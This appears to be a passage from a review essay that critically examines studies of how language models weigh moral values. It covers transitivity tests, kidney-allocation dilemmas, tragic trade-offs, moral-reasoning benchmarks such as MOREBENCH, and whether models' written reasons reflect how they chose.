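A model could pass the transitivity test through a habit that has nothing to do with morality. If the researchers always showed the items in the order of one list, a model that always picked the first situation would reproduce that list as a perfect ranking, and reversing the order would reverse the ranking. Wasson and colleagues therefore treat transitivity as necessary but not sufficient for weighing values. They also note that presentation order affects people's moral judgements, and that nobody has settled whether the effect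 is larger in models.

### How averaging can create an order

Researchers often average a model's answers across many questions before looking for a pattern. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models satisfied both the weak utility model and the mixture model. All four now ranked physical care first and loyalty last, and they nearly agreed on the rest. They appeared to share a moral hierarchy that resembled the order most people gave in an earlier study.

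For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the average order matched none of the individual sets. Wasson and colleagues say the same of GPT-5.2, but their detailed results show its average order in both presentations of its fourth block. Gemini is the clearest case because its averaged answers fitted a mixture of orders, although none of its 12 individual sets did.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model answers two sets of questions about x, y and z:

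| | P(x over y) | P(y over z) | P(x over z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Second set | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Both sets are circular. In the first, x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, and the second reverses each result. The average gives the consistent order xyz, which the model didn't follow in either set.

Averaging can also remove an order that was present in the separate data, at least under the weak utility model. Under the mixture model, averaging can produce a fit where the separate data had none, but data that already fit will still fit after averaging, because a mixture of mixtures is still a mixture. A study that pools its data before testing for a mixture is therefore biased towards finding one.

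*Utility Engineering* also pools answers, but across the two orders of the same question. This is easier to defend, because a model that answers "A" in both orders counts as indifferent. But the low rate of cycles describes the pooled answers, and somebody who consults a model about the burial ground will probably ask once and get whatever answer that wording produces.

Wasson and colleagues' results are limited because they ran all five models with reasoning switched off and read the first token, so the models could not work through a choice before answering. Earlier research has found that models can reach different conclusions when they elaborate first, but nobody has yet shown whether reasoning would make these choices more transitive. The study also left out Anthropic's Claude, whose token probabilities are not available.

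Labelling each wrong with a single principle also makes the rankings of principles harder to interpret. People had rated the physical-care violations as more severe than the loyalty violations in every block, so models that put the traps above the ambassador's joke may be responding to how bad each act is rather than ranking care above loyalty in general. This problem does not affect the tests of transitivity or the effect of swapping the options.

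### One consideration overrides the others

Allocating a kidney requires combining several considerations in one choice. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine models dilemmas in which two patients need the only available kidney. The dilemmas came from earlier studies of people.

In one experiment, each patient was either 30 or 70 years old, had either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and either had no other major health problems or had skin cancer in remission. These attributes gave eight possible patients, who could be compared in 28 pairs. As a group, the 289 human participants put age before drinking, but they could favour the older patient when the younger one both drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1, chose the younger patient regardless of drinking and health. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the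 lighter drinker. Two other versions of Gemini were less rigid and ranked the eight patients in the same order as people did.

Dickerson and colleagues compare the rigid pattern to a lexical ordering, but weights could also produce it. Suppose youth is worth 4 points, light drinking 2 and good health 1. The younger patient is always chosen, because 4 is more than 2 + 1. If the points are instead 4, 3 and 2, the younger patient is chosen over someone with either of the other advantages but not over someone with both, as could happen among the human participants. The experiment had only one age gap, of 40 years, so it cannot show whether the pattern comes from a lexical rule or a heavy weight. A model with a lexical priority for youth would choose a 30-year-old heavy drinker for the kidney even over a healthy, sober patient one year older.

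People may also be less flexible than they appear, because the human pattern comes from pooled answers. A group can seem to trade age against other attributes even when each member follows a fixed order of priorities. Imagine that a third of the participants care first about age, a third about drinking and a third about health, with age as the health group's tie-breaker. A young heavy drinker then beats an old light drinker of equal health by two votes to one. If the young patient has also had cancer, the health group switches sides and the old patient wins by two to one.

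Results from other dilemmas in the study were consistent with the DeepSeek results. When one patient was better in every respect, models and people agreed. When each patient was better in some respects, models often did not let child dependents or drinking habits compensate for a record of serious crimes, while people were willing to. Models also gave more importance than people did to the years of life a transplant would add, and less to time spent on the waiting list.

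The models' answers varied much less than people's. In a set of 14 dilemmas about age, drinking and dependents, 17.31% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.24% to 6.19% of model answers, depending on the model. The gap is partly due to the human answers coming from many people, while each model's came from asking one system repeatedly. A single person might also answer the same way every time. Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a hospital or firm would consult one model repeatedly, so its uniform answers would replace a range of human ones.

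They also let the decision-maker flip a coin instead of choosing a patient. People used this option across most of the dilemmas, but models seldom did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models, though still far less than people. Changing the option to "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" affected how often some models chose it, but the rate stayed low. Khan and colleagues, by contrast, found that an indifference option made a large difference, perhaps because their model was comparing lives that differed only in nationality, whereas the kidney patients differed in ways that a model could treat as reasons.

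A chooser who flips a coin between two patients may consider them equal, consider them on a par in Chang's sense, or want to avoid responsibility for the choice. Models rarely flip a coin, which shows that they usually pick one patient but not how they decide.

Training can change these priorities. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people and tested them on other decisions by the same people. The accuracy of one model, Qwen-3-14B, rose from 58% to 77%. The trained models also began to choose the coin flip. They learned how often people choose it, but not when. In more than 60% of the cases where they chose it, the person had made a definite choice.

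### Preferences that shift as a dilemma gets worse

The stakes of a negotiation change as talks proceed. In *The Staircase of Ethics*, Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond to changing stakes, using 3,302 five-step dilemmas. In one illustration, a person who badly needs money finds a wallet. A stranger who seems unfamiliar with it then claims it, and later threatens the finder with a knife. At each step, the model chooses between two actions that represent different values, and it has access to the earlier steps and its own earlier choices.

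The researchers scored how often each of nine models favoured a value when it was at stake, from −0.5 for always rejecting it to +0.5 for always choosing it. The score for care stayed between +0.13 and +0.24 in every model at every step. Scores for other values changed more. Gemini's score for fairness rose from +0.026 to +0.182 between the first step and the last, while Claude's score for sanctity fell from +0.02 to −0.083. When two values conflicted directly, the model's preference sometimes reversed. Llama chose authority over liberty 62% of the time at the first step and 33% at the last.

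Fixed weights can also produce these shifts, so the shifts do not establish Wu and colleagues' conclusion that models rely on local cues in each situation rather than on stable moral principles. Under additive scoring, a high enough offer for the burial ground also turned a refusal into a sale. The later steps of a dilemma raise the stakes by an amount the study does not measure, so a model might be applying the same weights to larger quantities. A strict lexical order of the values explains the shifts less well, because it would give the same answer at every step.

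The study also reports that models' preferences are non-transitive, but its main example does not contain a cycle. GPT-4o chose care over sanctity in 61% of cases, sanctity over fairness in 56% and care over fairness in 53%. These results fit the order care, sanctity, fairness. They also satisfy the condition for a mixture, since 0.61 + 0.56 − 0.53 is 0.64, below the limit of 1. Wu and colleagues find it odd that care beats fairness by a smaller margin than care beats sanctity or sanctity beats fairness. This is a fair objection to a scale on which every value has the same amount of noise, but a cycle would require fairness to beat care. In Qwen-Plus, which they call a more compelling case, the two values tie. The percentages also average over many different stories, so they are weak evidence of how a model chose in any one of them.

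The models' choices also depended on how the researchers presented the steps. When a model was given all five at once, it tended to apply one principle throughout, such as strict utilitarianism. It tended to favour care in the short term when given each step alone, but was less coherent from one step to the next.

### Weights, priorities or neither

The best evidence for stable weights comes from *Utility Engineering*, especially its results for gambles, which rigid priorities cannot easily explain. That evidence covers only one style of question, with the answers pooled, and the exchange rates are its least secure part. The kidney dilemmas support rigid priorities in some models, but each attribute had so few levels that heavy weights would produce the same choices. DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, was as rigid as the related model V3, so reasoning alone does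 not guarantee more flexible trade-offs.

Wasson and colleagues' results are consistent with most of the models they tested having no stable structure in their moral choices. GPT-5.2 comes closest to a consistent ranking, which could reflect either weights or priorities. *The Staircase of Ethics* provides evidence against a fixed lexical order, but its results could be explained by changing weights, fixed weights with rising stakes, or no weights at all.

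Some of this disagreement may come from the questions asked. A model can have a strong preference between saving a life and receiving a parrot, but only a slight one between a cruel remark and an insult to a judge. Its choices will look consistent when the preference is strong, but when it is weak, an option's position on the page can change the choice. If this is right, a party to a negotiation would see the least consistency in the hard cases, where it most needs to know what the model is giving up on its behalf.

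## Do models recognise choices in which a moral value is lost either way?

In a tragic trade-off, every option sacrifices a sacred value. A person who recognises this may hesitate, regret the loss or look for another way out. Additive scoring makes such a choice hard only when the options' totals are close, as it would a choice between two brands of coffee. How a model handles tragic trade-offs is therefore evidence of whether it does more than add up scores.

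### How people respond

After their experiment with the flooded village, Hanselmann and Tanner ran a second one with 130 Zurich students. In one tragic scenario, the student is the chief executive of a company criticised for poor working conditions in a Chinese factory. The student reads about proposed safety measures and rates how far safety at work is a value they would refuse to trade. The student then reads a proposal to protect the environment from the factories' waste and answers the same questions about that value. After answering both sets of questions, the student learns that the budget covers only one of the two proposals.

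The student answers five questions about how hard the decision is, such as how certain they feel and whether they need more time. They also mark their choice on a scale from 1 (clearly the first option) to 7 (clearly the second). In the taboo version, the rival proposal is to build more production facilities. Students found the tragic choices hardest, with an average of 4.64 out of 7, followed by the routine choice between two jobs (3.77) and the taboo choices (3.11).

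Choices in the two tragic scenarios averaged 3.93 and 3.96, almost exactly the midpoint. The standard deviations were about 2 points, so the students were divided rather than undecided, with many leaning clearly one way and many the other. People don't always split evenly in tragic choices. In the first experiment, where safety at work competed with the jobs of a third of the workforce, choices averaged 2.79, a lean towards safety.

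### Four models take the same test

In *Crocodile Tears*, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu gave this test to four models in April 2025. Each model took it 15 times, always in a new conversation, and each of the 60 runs contained one tragic, one taboo and one routine choice. The tragic choice was either the one about the factory or one between flood protection and training for unemployed adolescents. The table shows the models' average answers alongside the students' averages from the second experiment.

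| | Difficulty: tragic | Difficulty: taboo | Difficulty: routine | Choice: tragic | Choice: taboo | Choice: routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.60 | 2.06 | 5.61 | 2.40 | 1.53 | 4.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 5.20 | 2.93 | 5.42 | 2.93 | 1.93 | 3.93 |
| GPT-4o | 5.37 | 2.62 | 4.88 | 2.66 | 1.40 | 2.73 |
| Llama 3.2 90b | 3.60 | 1.60 | 3.80 | 2.60 | 1.06 | 3.13 |
| All four models | 4.69 | 2.30 | 4.93 | 2.65 | 1.48 | 3.45 |
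| Students | 4.64 | 3.11 | 3.77 | 3.93 and 3.96 | 1.67 and 2.08 | 2.74 |

The models, like the students, rated tragic choices as much harder than taboo ones, but they also rated the routine choice about as hard as the tragic ones, which the students did not. The order varied a lot between models. GPT-4o matched the students' order (tragic hardest, then routine, then taboo) in 13 of its 15 runs, DeepSeek and Llama in 5 each, and Claude in only 1. In its other runs, Claude rated the routine choice at least as hard as the tragic one.

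Hubbard and colleagues were more troubled by what the models chose. In 86.67% of the tragic cases, the models leaned towards the first option, which was always safety at work or flood protection. They took the midpoint in only 10%, compared with 51.67% of the routine cases. The researchers conclude that the models shed crocodile tears, because they appear to agonise and then almost always favour the same values. In the Ash Center interview *Crocodile tears, Can the ethical-moral intelligence of AI models be trusted?*, Hubbard says this suggests "a hidden hierarchy of values".

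### Are the tears false?

Counting only which way a model leaned treats a hesitant 3 the same as an emphatic 1. The models' average choice was 1.35 points from the midpoint in tragic cases and 2.52 points in taboo cases, so they leaned about half as far when they reported more difficulty. This is roughly what one would expect if the difficulty ratings were meaningful. GPT-4o also leaned almost as far towards one of the jobs (average choice 2.73) as towards the safety option in tragic cases (2.66), so it wasn't unusually decisive about those cases.

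Hubbard and colleagues also write that the models showed more certainty than people, but a rough check using the published averages and standard deviations suggests that individual students were, if anything, more decisive than individual runs of a model. In tragic cases, the typical distance from the midpoint was about 2.0 points for students and 1.7 for models, measured as the root mean square, which combines the average and the spread.

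The models differed from the students mainly in leaning the same way as each other. Some of that uniformity comes from comparing four systems, each asked 15 times, with a group of different people. The kidney dilemmas had the same problem. Consistent answers also don't show that a model found the choice easy, since a judge can find a case hard and still rule the same way every time.

Even so, four models from four companies agreed where students were divided. Hubbard and colleagues suggest this is because the models follow a rigid and narrow moral code that puts immediate threats to human safety first. The results fit that explanation, but the models could also be giving physical safety a lot of weight without always putting it first, since neither of the two tragic scenarios varied how much safety was at stake. They could also have judged that a village that has just flooded needs defences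 before a training scheme.

The order of the options may also have affected the models' choices. Hanselmann and Tanner randomised it for their students. Hubbard and colleagues describe two forms of the test with different combinations of scenarios, but do not mention swapping the two options within a scenario. Across all three types of trade-off, the models leaned towards the second option in only 5 of 180 choices. In Wasson and colleagues' study, swapping the order of two wrongs often changed models' moral rankings, so some of the agreement here could come from a preference for the first option. This preference is unlikely to explain all of it, because Claude and DeepSeek usually stayed at or near the midpoint when choosing between the jobs.

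The models rated how sacred each option was, but the paper does not report these ratings, which would help in interpreting the choices. If a model held flood protection sacred but not the training scheme, the choice was a taboo trade-off for that model, and it had good reason to choose flood protection every time. Hubbard and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not have recognised the choices as tragic. However, the models' difficulty ratings were about twice as high for these choices as for the taboo ones, which suggests that they recognised some difference.

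The taboo choices are only modest evidence against the charge that models trade sacred values for material gain. In all 60 runs, the model chose safety or flood protection over the material good. But additive scoring could produce the same choices, the sacred option may always have been presented first, and the test did not increase the material gain to see whether a model would eventually choose it.

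### Judging for someone who is torn

A negotiator has to recognise when the party it represents is torn, whatever it would choose itself. *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 345 real dilemmas from medicine, business, journalism and government, each about 520 words long. For each dilemma, GPT-4o drafted and people corrected 11 descriptions of a "Character A" with particular values. The model had to say whether this character would find a certain action acceptable, answering "Yes", "No" or "Ambiguous".

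When the character saw both sides but favoured one, Claude Sonnet answered correctly 94% of the time and GPT-4o 93%. When the character supported both sides equally, the correct answer was "Ambiguous", and the two models' accuracy fell to 49% and 38%. Guessing would score 33%. Mistral-123B did best on these balanced cases, at 63%, but scored only 85% when the character favoured one side. Some of the difference between models may therefore come from how readily they answer "Ambiguous".

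The models were better at predicting discomfort. Lee and colleagues asked the models whether a character who saw both sides but favoured one would find the decision mentally or emotionally uncomfortable. Claude Sonnet was right 88% of the time and GPT-4o 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. This resembles the *Crocodile Tears* result, in which models reported difficulty but seldom chose the midpoint.

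"Ambiguous" may not be the only right answer for a balanced character. The question was whether the action is acceptable, and somebody who considers two options on a par, in Chang's sense, might find either one acceptable and so reasonably answer "Yes". But the student annotators gave the intended answer almost every time without knowing it, so most readers apparently understood the question as Lee and colleagues did.

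People's views can also change during a negotiation, and the models handled this badly. For characters who began on one side and came to support both equally, Claude Sonnet identified the earlier view 99% of the time and the current one 44%. The opposite mistake occurred with characters who kept their values after an experience that challenged them. Claude Haiku identified what these characters had thought before in 89% of cases, but identified that they still thought it in only 32%. A negotiator that made this mistake could report that the community was softening its position when it had just refused again.

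### Offering a third option

Both tests fix the options in advance, while a good negotiator would ask whether there are others. People often choose a middle course between moral values when they can. Choi, Yang and colleagues cite an experiment on a wartime dilemma in which 71% of 1,745 participants chose an intermediate option at least once. Their own study, *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), examined what happens when models are given such options and whether models can write them.

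The researchers assembled 307 dilemmas with two options each. About half came from film plots, and the rest described situations that an AI system might face. They then added two alternatives to every dilemma. The first, a compromise, uses a definite rule to keep a core aim from each side. In the dispute over the mine, the company might dig only where surveys show no graves, and stop if it finds remains. The second, a reframed alternative, changes the question by bringing in a new principle, a forgotten stakeholder or a different timescale. For example, the parties might consult descendants who live elsewhere and then put the land in a trust.

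Fifteen models and a small group of people, all under 35, chose among the four options, which appeared in shuffled order. The people and most of the models chose the compromise most often. But how often the models chose an alternative to the original pair depended heavily on who had written the alternatives. Humans wrote them for 164 dilemmas and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143.

| Who chose | Took an alternative written by people | Took an alternative written by GPT-5 |
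|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| All 15 models | 41.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 90.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.4% | 66.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 23.2% | 74.8% |

Pooling the two sets would hide this difference, because the overall rate is about 60% for the models and 61% for people. Choi and colleagues warn that the two sets contain different dilemmas, so authorship may not be the cause. But if GPT-5's alternatives were better, we might expect people to choose them more often too, and they barely did. The models may all favour a certain style of writing. If so, a model might reject a workable compromise because of how a villager worded it, and accept one that sounds like its own writing.

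The models' choices also depended on the prompt. The standard instructions told them to consider whether each option was ethical, feasible and helpful in resolving the conflict. With a neutral prompt, the share of dilemmas in which Claude Opus 4.5 took an alternative fell from 66.1% to 53.4%. Llama 4's share fell from 59.3% to 45.9%, and GPT-5's from 66.1% to 61.6%. The models also took alternatives less often in the film dilemmas about safety and security, which fits the preference for physical safety reported in *Crocodile Tears*, although this category was one of the smaller ones.

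Models can write good alternatives when asked. Evaluators compared pairs of compromises written by people, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5. They preferred the human compromise in 29.3% of its comparisons and each model's in more than 57%. For reframed alternatives, they preferred the human version in 23.7% of its comparisons and GPT-5's in 67.7%. GPT-5's reframed alternatives scored much lower on feasibility, at 43.8%, about the same as people's (43.0%).

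The human writers were mostly graduate students who were asked to cover at least 15 dilemmas in about two hours, which left roughly eight minutes for each pair of alternatives. An experienced mediator with more time would be harder to outperform. The prompts also told the models to produce a compromise or a new framing, so the results do not show whether a model asked "sell or refuse?" would suggest one unprompted.

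Readiness to compromise can be a failure to recognise what is at stake. In dilemmas where people preferred one of the two original options, the models on average chose an original option only about half the time, and otherwise took an alternative. In the film dilemmas, adding the alternatives also reduced how often the models' choices expressed freedom, by 4.4 to 7.5 percentage points in the seven models that Choi and colleagues compared in detail, against 0.8 points for people. The models may have given up some freedom for a compromise more easily than people did. If a community holds that nobody may dig up the dead, a plan to move only half the graves appears to preserve one aim from each side, but the community would still see it as a violation.

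## Do the reasons models write weigh the values at stake?

A model's choices are often consistent with either giving a value a heavy weight or following a strict rule, as they were in the kidney dilemmas. The reasons many models write, before or after answering, might help to tell the two apart. A model that writes that the burial ground is worth more than $60 million but less than $80 million is valuing it in money, while one that writes that nobody may dig up the dead whatever the company pays is applying a rule. Most of the reasons models write fall between these two.

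### Grading the reasoning instead of the answer

In *MOREBENCH*, Chiu and colleagues (2025) graded models' reasoning separately from their conclusions. They assembled 1,000 moral dilemmas in which either a person asks for advice or an AI system has to act alone. In one, the leader of a Himalayan expedition must decide whether to push on for the summit although the most reliable climber shows early signs of altitude sickness. Turning back would protect the climber but lose data that might help doctors treat oxygen deprivation.

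The researchers recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy. For each dilemma, one expert listed at least 20 things that good reasoning should contain or avoid, and a second expert revised the list. The lists contain 23,018 criteria in total, each weighted from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). A language model then checks another model's text against the criteria. The score is a weighted sum, designed to run from 0, for a text with everything it should avoid and nothing it should contain, to 100 for the opposite.

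Chiu and colleagues mainly graded the thinking trace, the text a reasoning model writes before its final answer. The table shows the share of criteria that 14 models satisfied.

| Dimension | What the reasoning should do | Average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Notice the relevant considerations | 52.7% | 32.1% to 69.1% |
| Clear process | Proceed clearly and support its claims | 53.6% | 32.1% to 71.0% |
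| Logical process | Explain how the considerations combine | 47.9% | 26.9% to 65.1% |
| Helpful outcome | Clarify the available actions | 50.1% | 27.0% to 71.1% |
| Harmless outcome | Avoid illegal or harmful advice | 81.1% | 72.0% to 85.5% |

These averages match the individual models' scores. The paper's text gives lower averages, including 41.5% for logical process and 77.5% for harmless outcome. All the models date from 2025 and now have successors.

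Chiu and colleagues conclude that models avoid harm well but integrate moral considerations poorly, a contrast that is weaker than it looks. The models missed nearly as many criteria for identifying considerations, being clear and being helpful, so integrating them does not stand out as a weakness. In the expedition's rubric, both criteria for a harmless outcome are things to avoid, such as recommending that the team leave Alex behind, so a blank response would meet them.

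The scores also depend on how much a model writes, because a longer trace has more chances to meet a criterion. The largest model did not score highest in any of the five families with several model sizes, but after a correction for length, it scored highest in four of them. For closed models such as GPT-5, the researchers usually had only a generated summary of the trace, which may omit a step needed to meet a criterion.

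A later evaluation, *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the form of an answer can change such scores. It used arguments from three encyclopedia articles on ethical theories, and either gave a model the premises and asked for the conclusion or gave it the conclusion and asked for the premises. One argument starts from the claim that not all values reduce to a single ground such as pleasure, and concludes that deception and breaking promises are wrong even when they cause no pain.

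They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision P (the share of the model's claims that are right) and recall R (the share of the right claims that the model gives):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Twelve models had average F1 scores between 0.39 and 0.51. The scores are low partly because the models often listed several conclusions where the answer key had one. A model that lists four conclusions, including the correct one, has a precision of 0.25, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.4. The models also tended to split the conclusion about deception and promises into two correct claims, which earned them no credit.

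Kierans and colleagues then changed the instructions for a second group of five models. When they told Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to find, its score on those questions rose from 0.510 to 0.662. When they asked for exactly one conclusion, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell to 0.200. When they picked the best format for each model after seeing the results, all five scored between 0.65 and 0.68. Using a single improved format for all five models raised the average from 0.51 to 0.58, with GPT-5.1 about 0.09 ahead of the rest.

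Removing the source passage lowered scores little and sometimes raised them, so the models were probably recalling well-known arguments. The judging model agreed only moderately with a human rater, and no people took the test for comparison. The scores are therefore not a reliable measure of how well models reason. Models can evidently restate a case for value pluralism, but the test doesn't show whether they would use one in a negotiation where someone offers money for graves.

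The graders in *MOREBENCH* may have created a similar problem. They prompted models only for "reasoning and decision", without indicating that the expedition's rubric awards two points for noting that Alex is the strongest climber.

### Does the rubric reward weighing?

A rubric can also build in the habit it is supposed to examine. The instructions to the philosophers define a logical process partly as one that "assigns weights/importance/priority rules" to the moral considerations. Priority rules include lexical priority, so a model could earn credit for putting the graves ahead of any payment. The definition leaves less room for Raz's view that refusing to compare can be the right response.

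*MoReBench* by Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) is Scale AI's own account of the benchmark, which the company helped to build. It discusses a dilemma about an AI chess tutor whose pupils have come to depend on it, and faults Gemini 2.5 Pro for failing "the basic logical test of using weighted trade-offs". If the rubric really tested for weighted trade-offs, a high score would support the charge that models turn values into quantities.

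The criterion that Gemini failed awards two points for considering that pupils will do worse in tournaments if their thinking is stunted, which is a prediction about chess rather than a weighing of values. Handoko and colleagues praise GPT-5-mini for writing that fewer suggestions could promote independent thinking but might lessen the value of the AI's support, and for proposing an adaptive approach. That passage contains a trade-off and a compromise, but no indication of how much either side matters.

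Under the full rubric for the expedition dilemma, a text gets 3 points for summarising the dilemma and 2 for recognising that it involves several moral issues. It gets 3 more for weighing at least two competing values and another 3 for balancing Alex's safety against the lost research. Declining to weigh earns no points in itself, and a text that calls one option "universally the correct option" loses 3. The experts put that last criterion under harmless outcome, the same category as the criterion on abandoning Alex.

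This rubric penalises overlooking consequences more than refusing to weigh the values. It has 51 points, counting the 6 for avoiding its two negative criteria. Suppose a model writes that no leader may ever risk a climber's life for research, but otherwise meets the rubric. It would lose the 6 points for weighing and probably the 3 for the categorical claim, and score 42 of 51, or 82%. Another model might weigh the two values carefully but ignore all seven criteria for logical process, which concern matters such as lost grants, damaged reputations and the burden of a sick climber. It would lose 17 points and score 67%.

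Chiu and colleagues checked their rubrics for bias. Experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas, and the two sets scored about the same (0.53 and 0.55). This supports the claim that the rubrics are neutral between conclusions. However, the experts were told that a high-quality argument should weigh competing values and principles, so the check did not include a good argument for refusing to weigh them.

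### Rules, consequences and head counts

Philosophers usually associate strict refusals with deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules, and weighing with consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Models can write in either style when told to. In a separate set of 150 dilemmas, Chiu and colleagues told the models which theory to follow, and the models scored 65.9% on Kantian deontology and 64.8% on utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism.

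*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) examines which style of reasoning models use when nobody names a theory. The researchers wrote 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed and it can save only one of two groups. The groups differ in size or in attributes such as age and social status. Each model either reasoned before choosing or chose first and then explained its choice. The researchers sorted the models' reasons into 16 kinds. Eight were consequentialist, such as saving the most lives, and eight were deontological, such as treating everyone equally or obeying the law.

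| | Reasons before the choice | Reasons after the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist reasons | 52.6% | 61.5% |
| Deontological reasons | 47.4% | 38.5% |
| Saved the larger group, when sizes differed | 79.2% | 64.1% |

The first two rows follow from the average gap between the two kinds of reason, which was 0.052 before the choice and 0.230 after it. Reasoning before the choice was nearly balanced on average and leaned slightly towards consequentialism, though it favoured deontology in dilemmas about gender. This average conflicts with the abstract, where Samway and colleagues write that reasoning before the choice tends to favour deontology. The shift towards consequentialist reasons in later explanations is better supported.

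Models that reasoned before choosing gave fewer consequentialist reasons, yet they saved the larger group more often, possibly because some deontological reasons also support counting lives. Models that appealed to equality more often before choosing also tended to save more people. If every life counts the same, five lives count for more than one. Conversely, a model that always saves the greater number could be following a rule without weighing anything. Labeling a reason consequentialist or deontological is therefore not enough to tell whether a model has turned the values into quantities.

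Samway and colleagues suggest that training models to reason at length may strengthen their tendency to make numerical trade-offs. They paired six reasoning models with similar ordinary models told to think first. In all six pairs, the reasoning model saved the larger group more often, though sometimes only slightly. In five, it also gave a larger share of consequentialist reasons.

Every model also gave more deontological reasons when the groups were the same size than when one was larger. Models seem to rely on quantities when they have them, and a negotiation full of prices would give them many, although the study involved no money.

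### Which values and facts reach the page

A model's reasons can oversimplify a conflict by leaving values out. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared the values that people and models mention when they judge the same behaviour. The researchers took 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly, and rewrote them to hide their origin. Ten models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Opus, judged each dilemma as many times as people had, and gave a reason each time. The researchers grouped the values in these reasons into 60 categories.

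The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their value mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Nine values appeared on both lists, but the models mentioned them far more often. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

The gap was smaller within a single dilemma. Russo and colleagues measured variety within each dilemma using normalised entropy, which is 0 when every reason cites the same value and 1 when all values appear equally often. It averaged 0.46 for models and 0.57 for people. As in the kidney study, some of that difference comes from comparing many people with one model.

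The number of values a negotiator mentions doesn't show whether it puts them on a common scale. It could mention only two and refuse to trade one for the other, or mention sixty and add them all up. The remedy that Russo and colleagues tested made the reasons more varied and the verdicts closer to people's, using values already expressed as quantities. The prompt gave the model a sample of the values that people cite on the topic, each with an importance score, and the scores summed to one. The top ten values' share of mentions fell to 51.3%, and the average gap between the models' verdicts and people's was 8 percentage points, compared with 22 for the best alternative.

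The reasons models write can also leave out facts, but most tests describe a dilemma in a few sentences that already pick out what matters. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 studies of models' moral competence and found only one that gave models a raw stream of information. Fewer than half (33) asked models to justify their verdicts.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) graded answers from models and people on five skills: identifying the morally relevant features, weighting their importance, giving moral reasons for them, reaching a coherent judgement and recognising missing information. On standard scenarios, models generally outperformed people without expert training. GPT-4o did better than people on four of the five skills, according to *Language Model Moral Competence*, a summary by MINT Lab, the research group several of the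 researchers belong to.

The researchers then wrote new scenarios that mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded words. This time several models did worse than people, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had particular trouble identifying what was relevant. The irrelevant details may not fully explain the worse results, because the standard scenarios, but not the new ones, could have been in the models' training data. Kilov and colleagues also treat weighting as part of moral skill, so their test is open to the same objection as the *MOREBENCH* rubrics.

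The documents in the dispute over the mine might run to hundreds of pages, with one sentence about the ancestors between two haulage schedules. A model that missed the sentence would negotiate as though the burial ground were ordinary land, rather than giving it too low a weight. Its reasons might look sensible to anyone who had not read the documents, and a model acting as judge could miss the same sentence. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) propose a test that avoids judges that would need the skill being tested.

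### Reasons and the process behind a choice

A model's stated reasons may not describe how it reached its choice, even when they are complete and well organised. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) discusses what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, in which a model imitates the surface form of moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. The language of weighing is easy to imitate because models learn from what people write, and people write that they have "weighed everything up" about decisions that involved no quantities. The phrase is therefore weak evidence that a model added up scores, just as a sentence about human dignity is weak evidence that it followed a rule.

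A model's written reasoning can influence its answer only if it comes before the answer, because the model continues from the words it has already written. Even then, the model might have given the same answer without it. Samway and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models do not consistently base their answers on the reasoning they write.

In the researchers' own data, the reasons models gave before choosing correlated more strongly with how often they saved the larger group than the reasons they gave afterwards. The researchers take this as a sign that earlier reasoning is more faithful, but acknowledge that they cannot establish causation. The correlations also compare whole models with one another, so they show that models which often cite the number of lives tend to save more people, but not that citing it produced any particular choice.

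Written reasons can also omit other influences on the answer, such as the order of the options, which often swayed the models in Wasson and colleagues' study. Those models wrote no reasons, but if option order also sways a model that does, an explanation that mentions only cruelty or disrespect will be incomplete. The values a model endorses in general may also be a poor guide to how it judges particular cases. MINT Lab describes a study in which GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 rated abstract moral values and then judged concrete cases. The ratings explained between 1% and 10% of the variation in the models' judgements, compared with 17% to 38% for people.

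Users may not see a model's original reasoning, and Handoko and colleagues warn that a summary can make illogical reasoning look more coherent. The final answer is not a reliable substitute, since Chiu and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.47) between models' scores for their reasoning traces and for their final answers after correcting for length. Without the correction it was 0.21, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

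Chiu and colleagues defend the study of traces by arguing that hard problems require working memory. If a model can't solve a problem without writing down intermediate steps, its trace must contain some of the reasoning behind its answer. That argument is more convincing for a negotiation with dozens of linked issues than for a choice between two wrongs, which a model can make in a single token. If a model compares every haulage schedule in a long trace about the mine and never mentions the graves, it is reasonable to suspect that the graves had little effect on its proposal.

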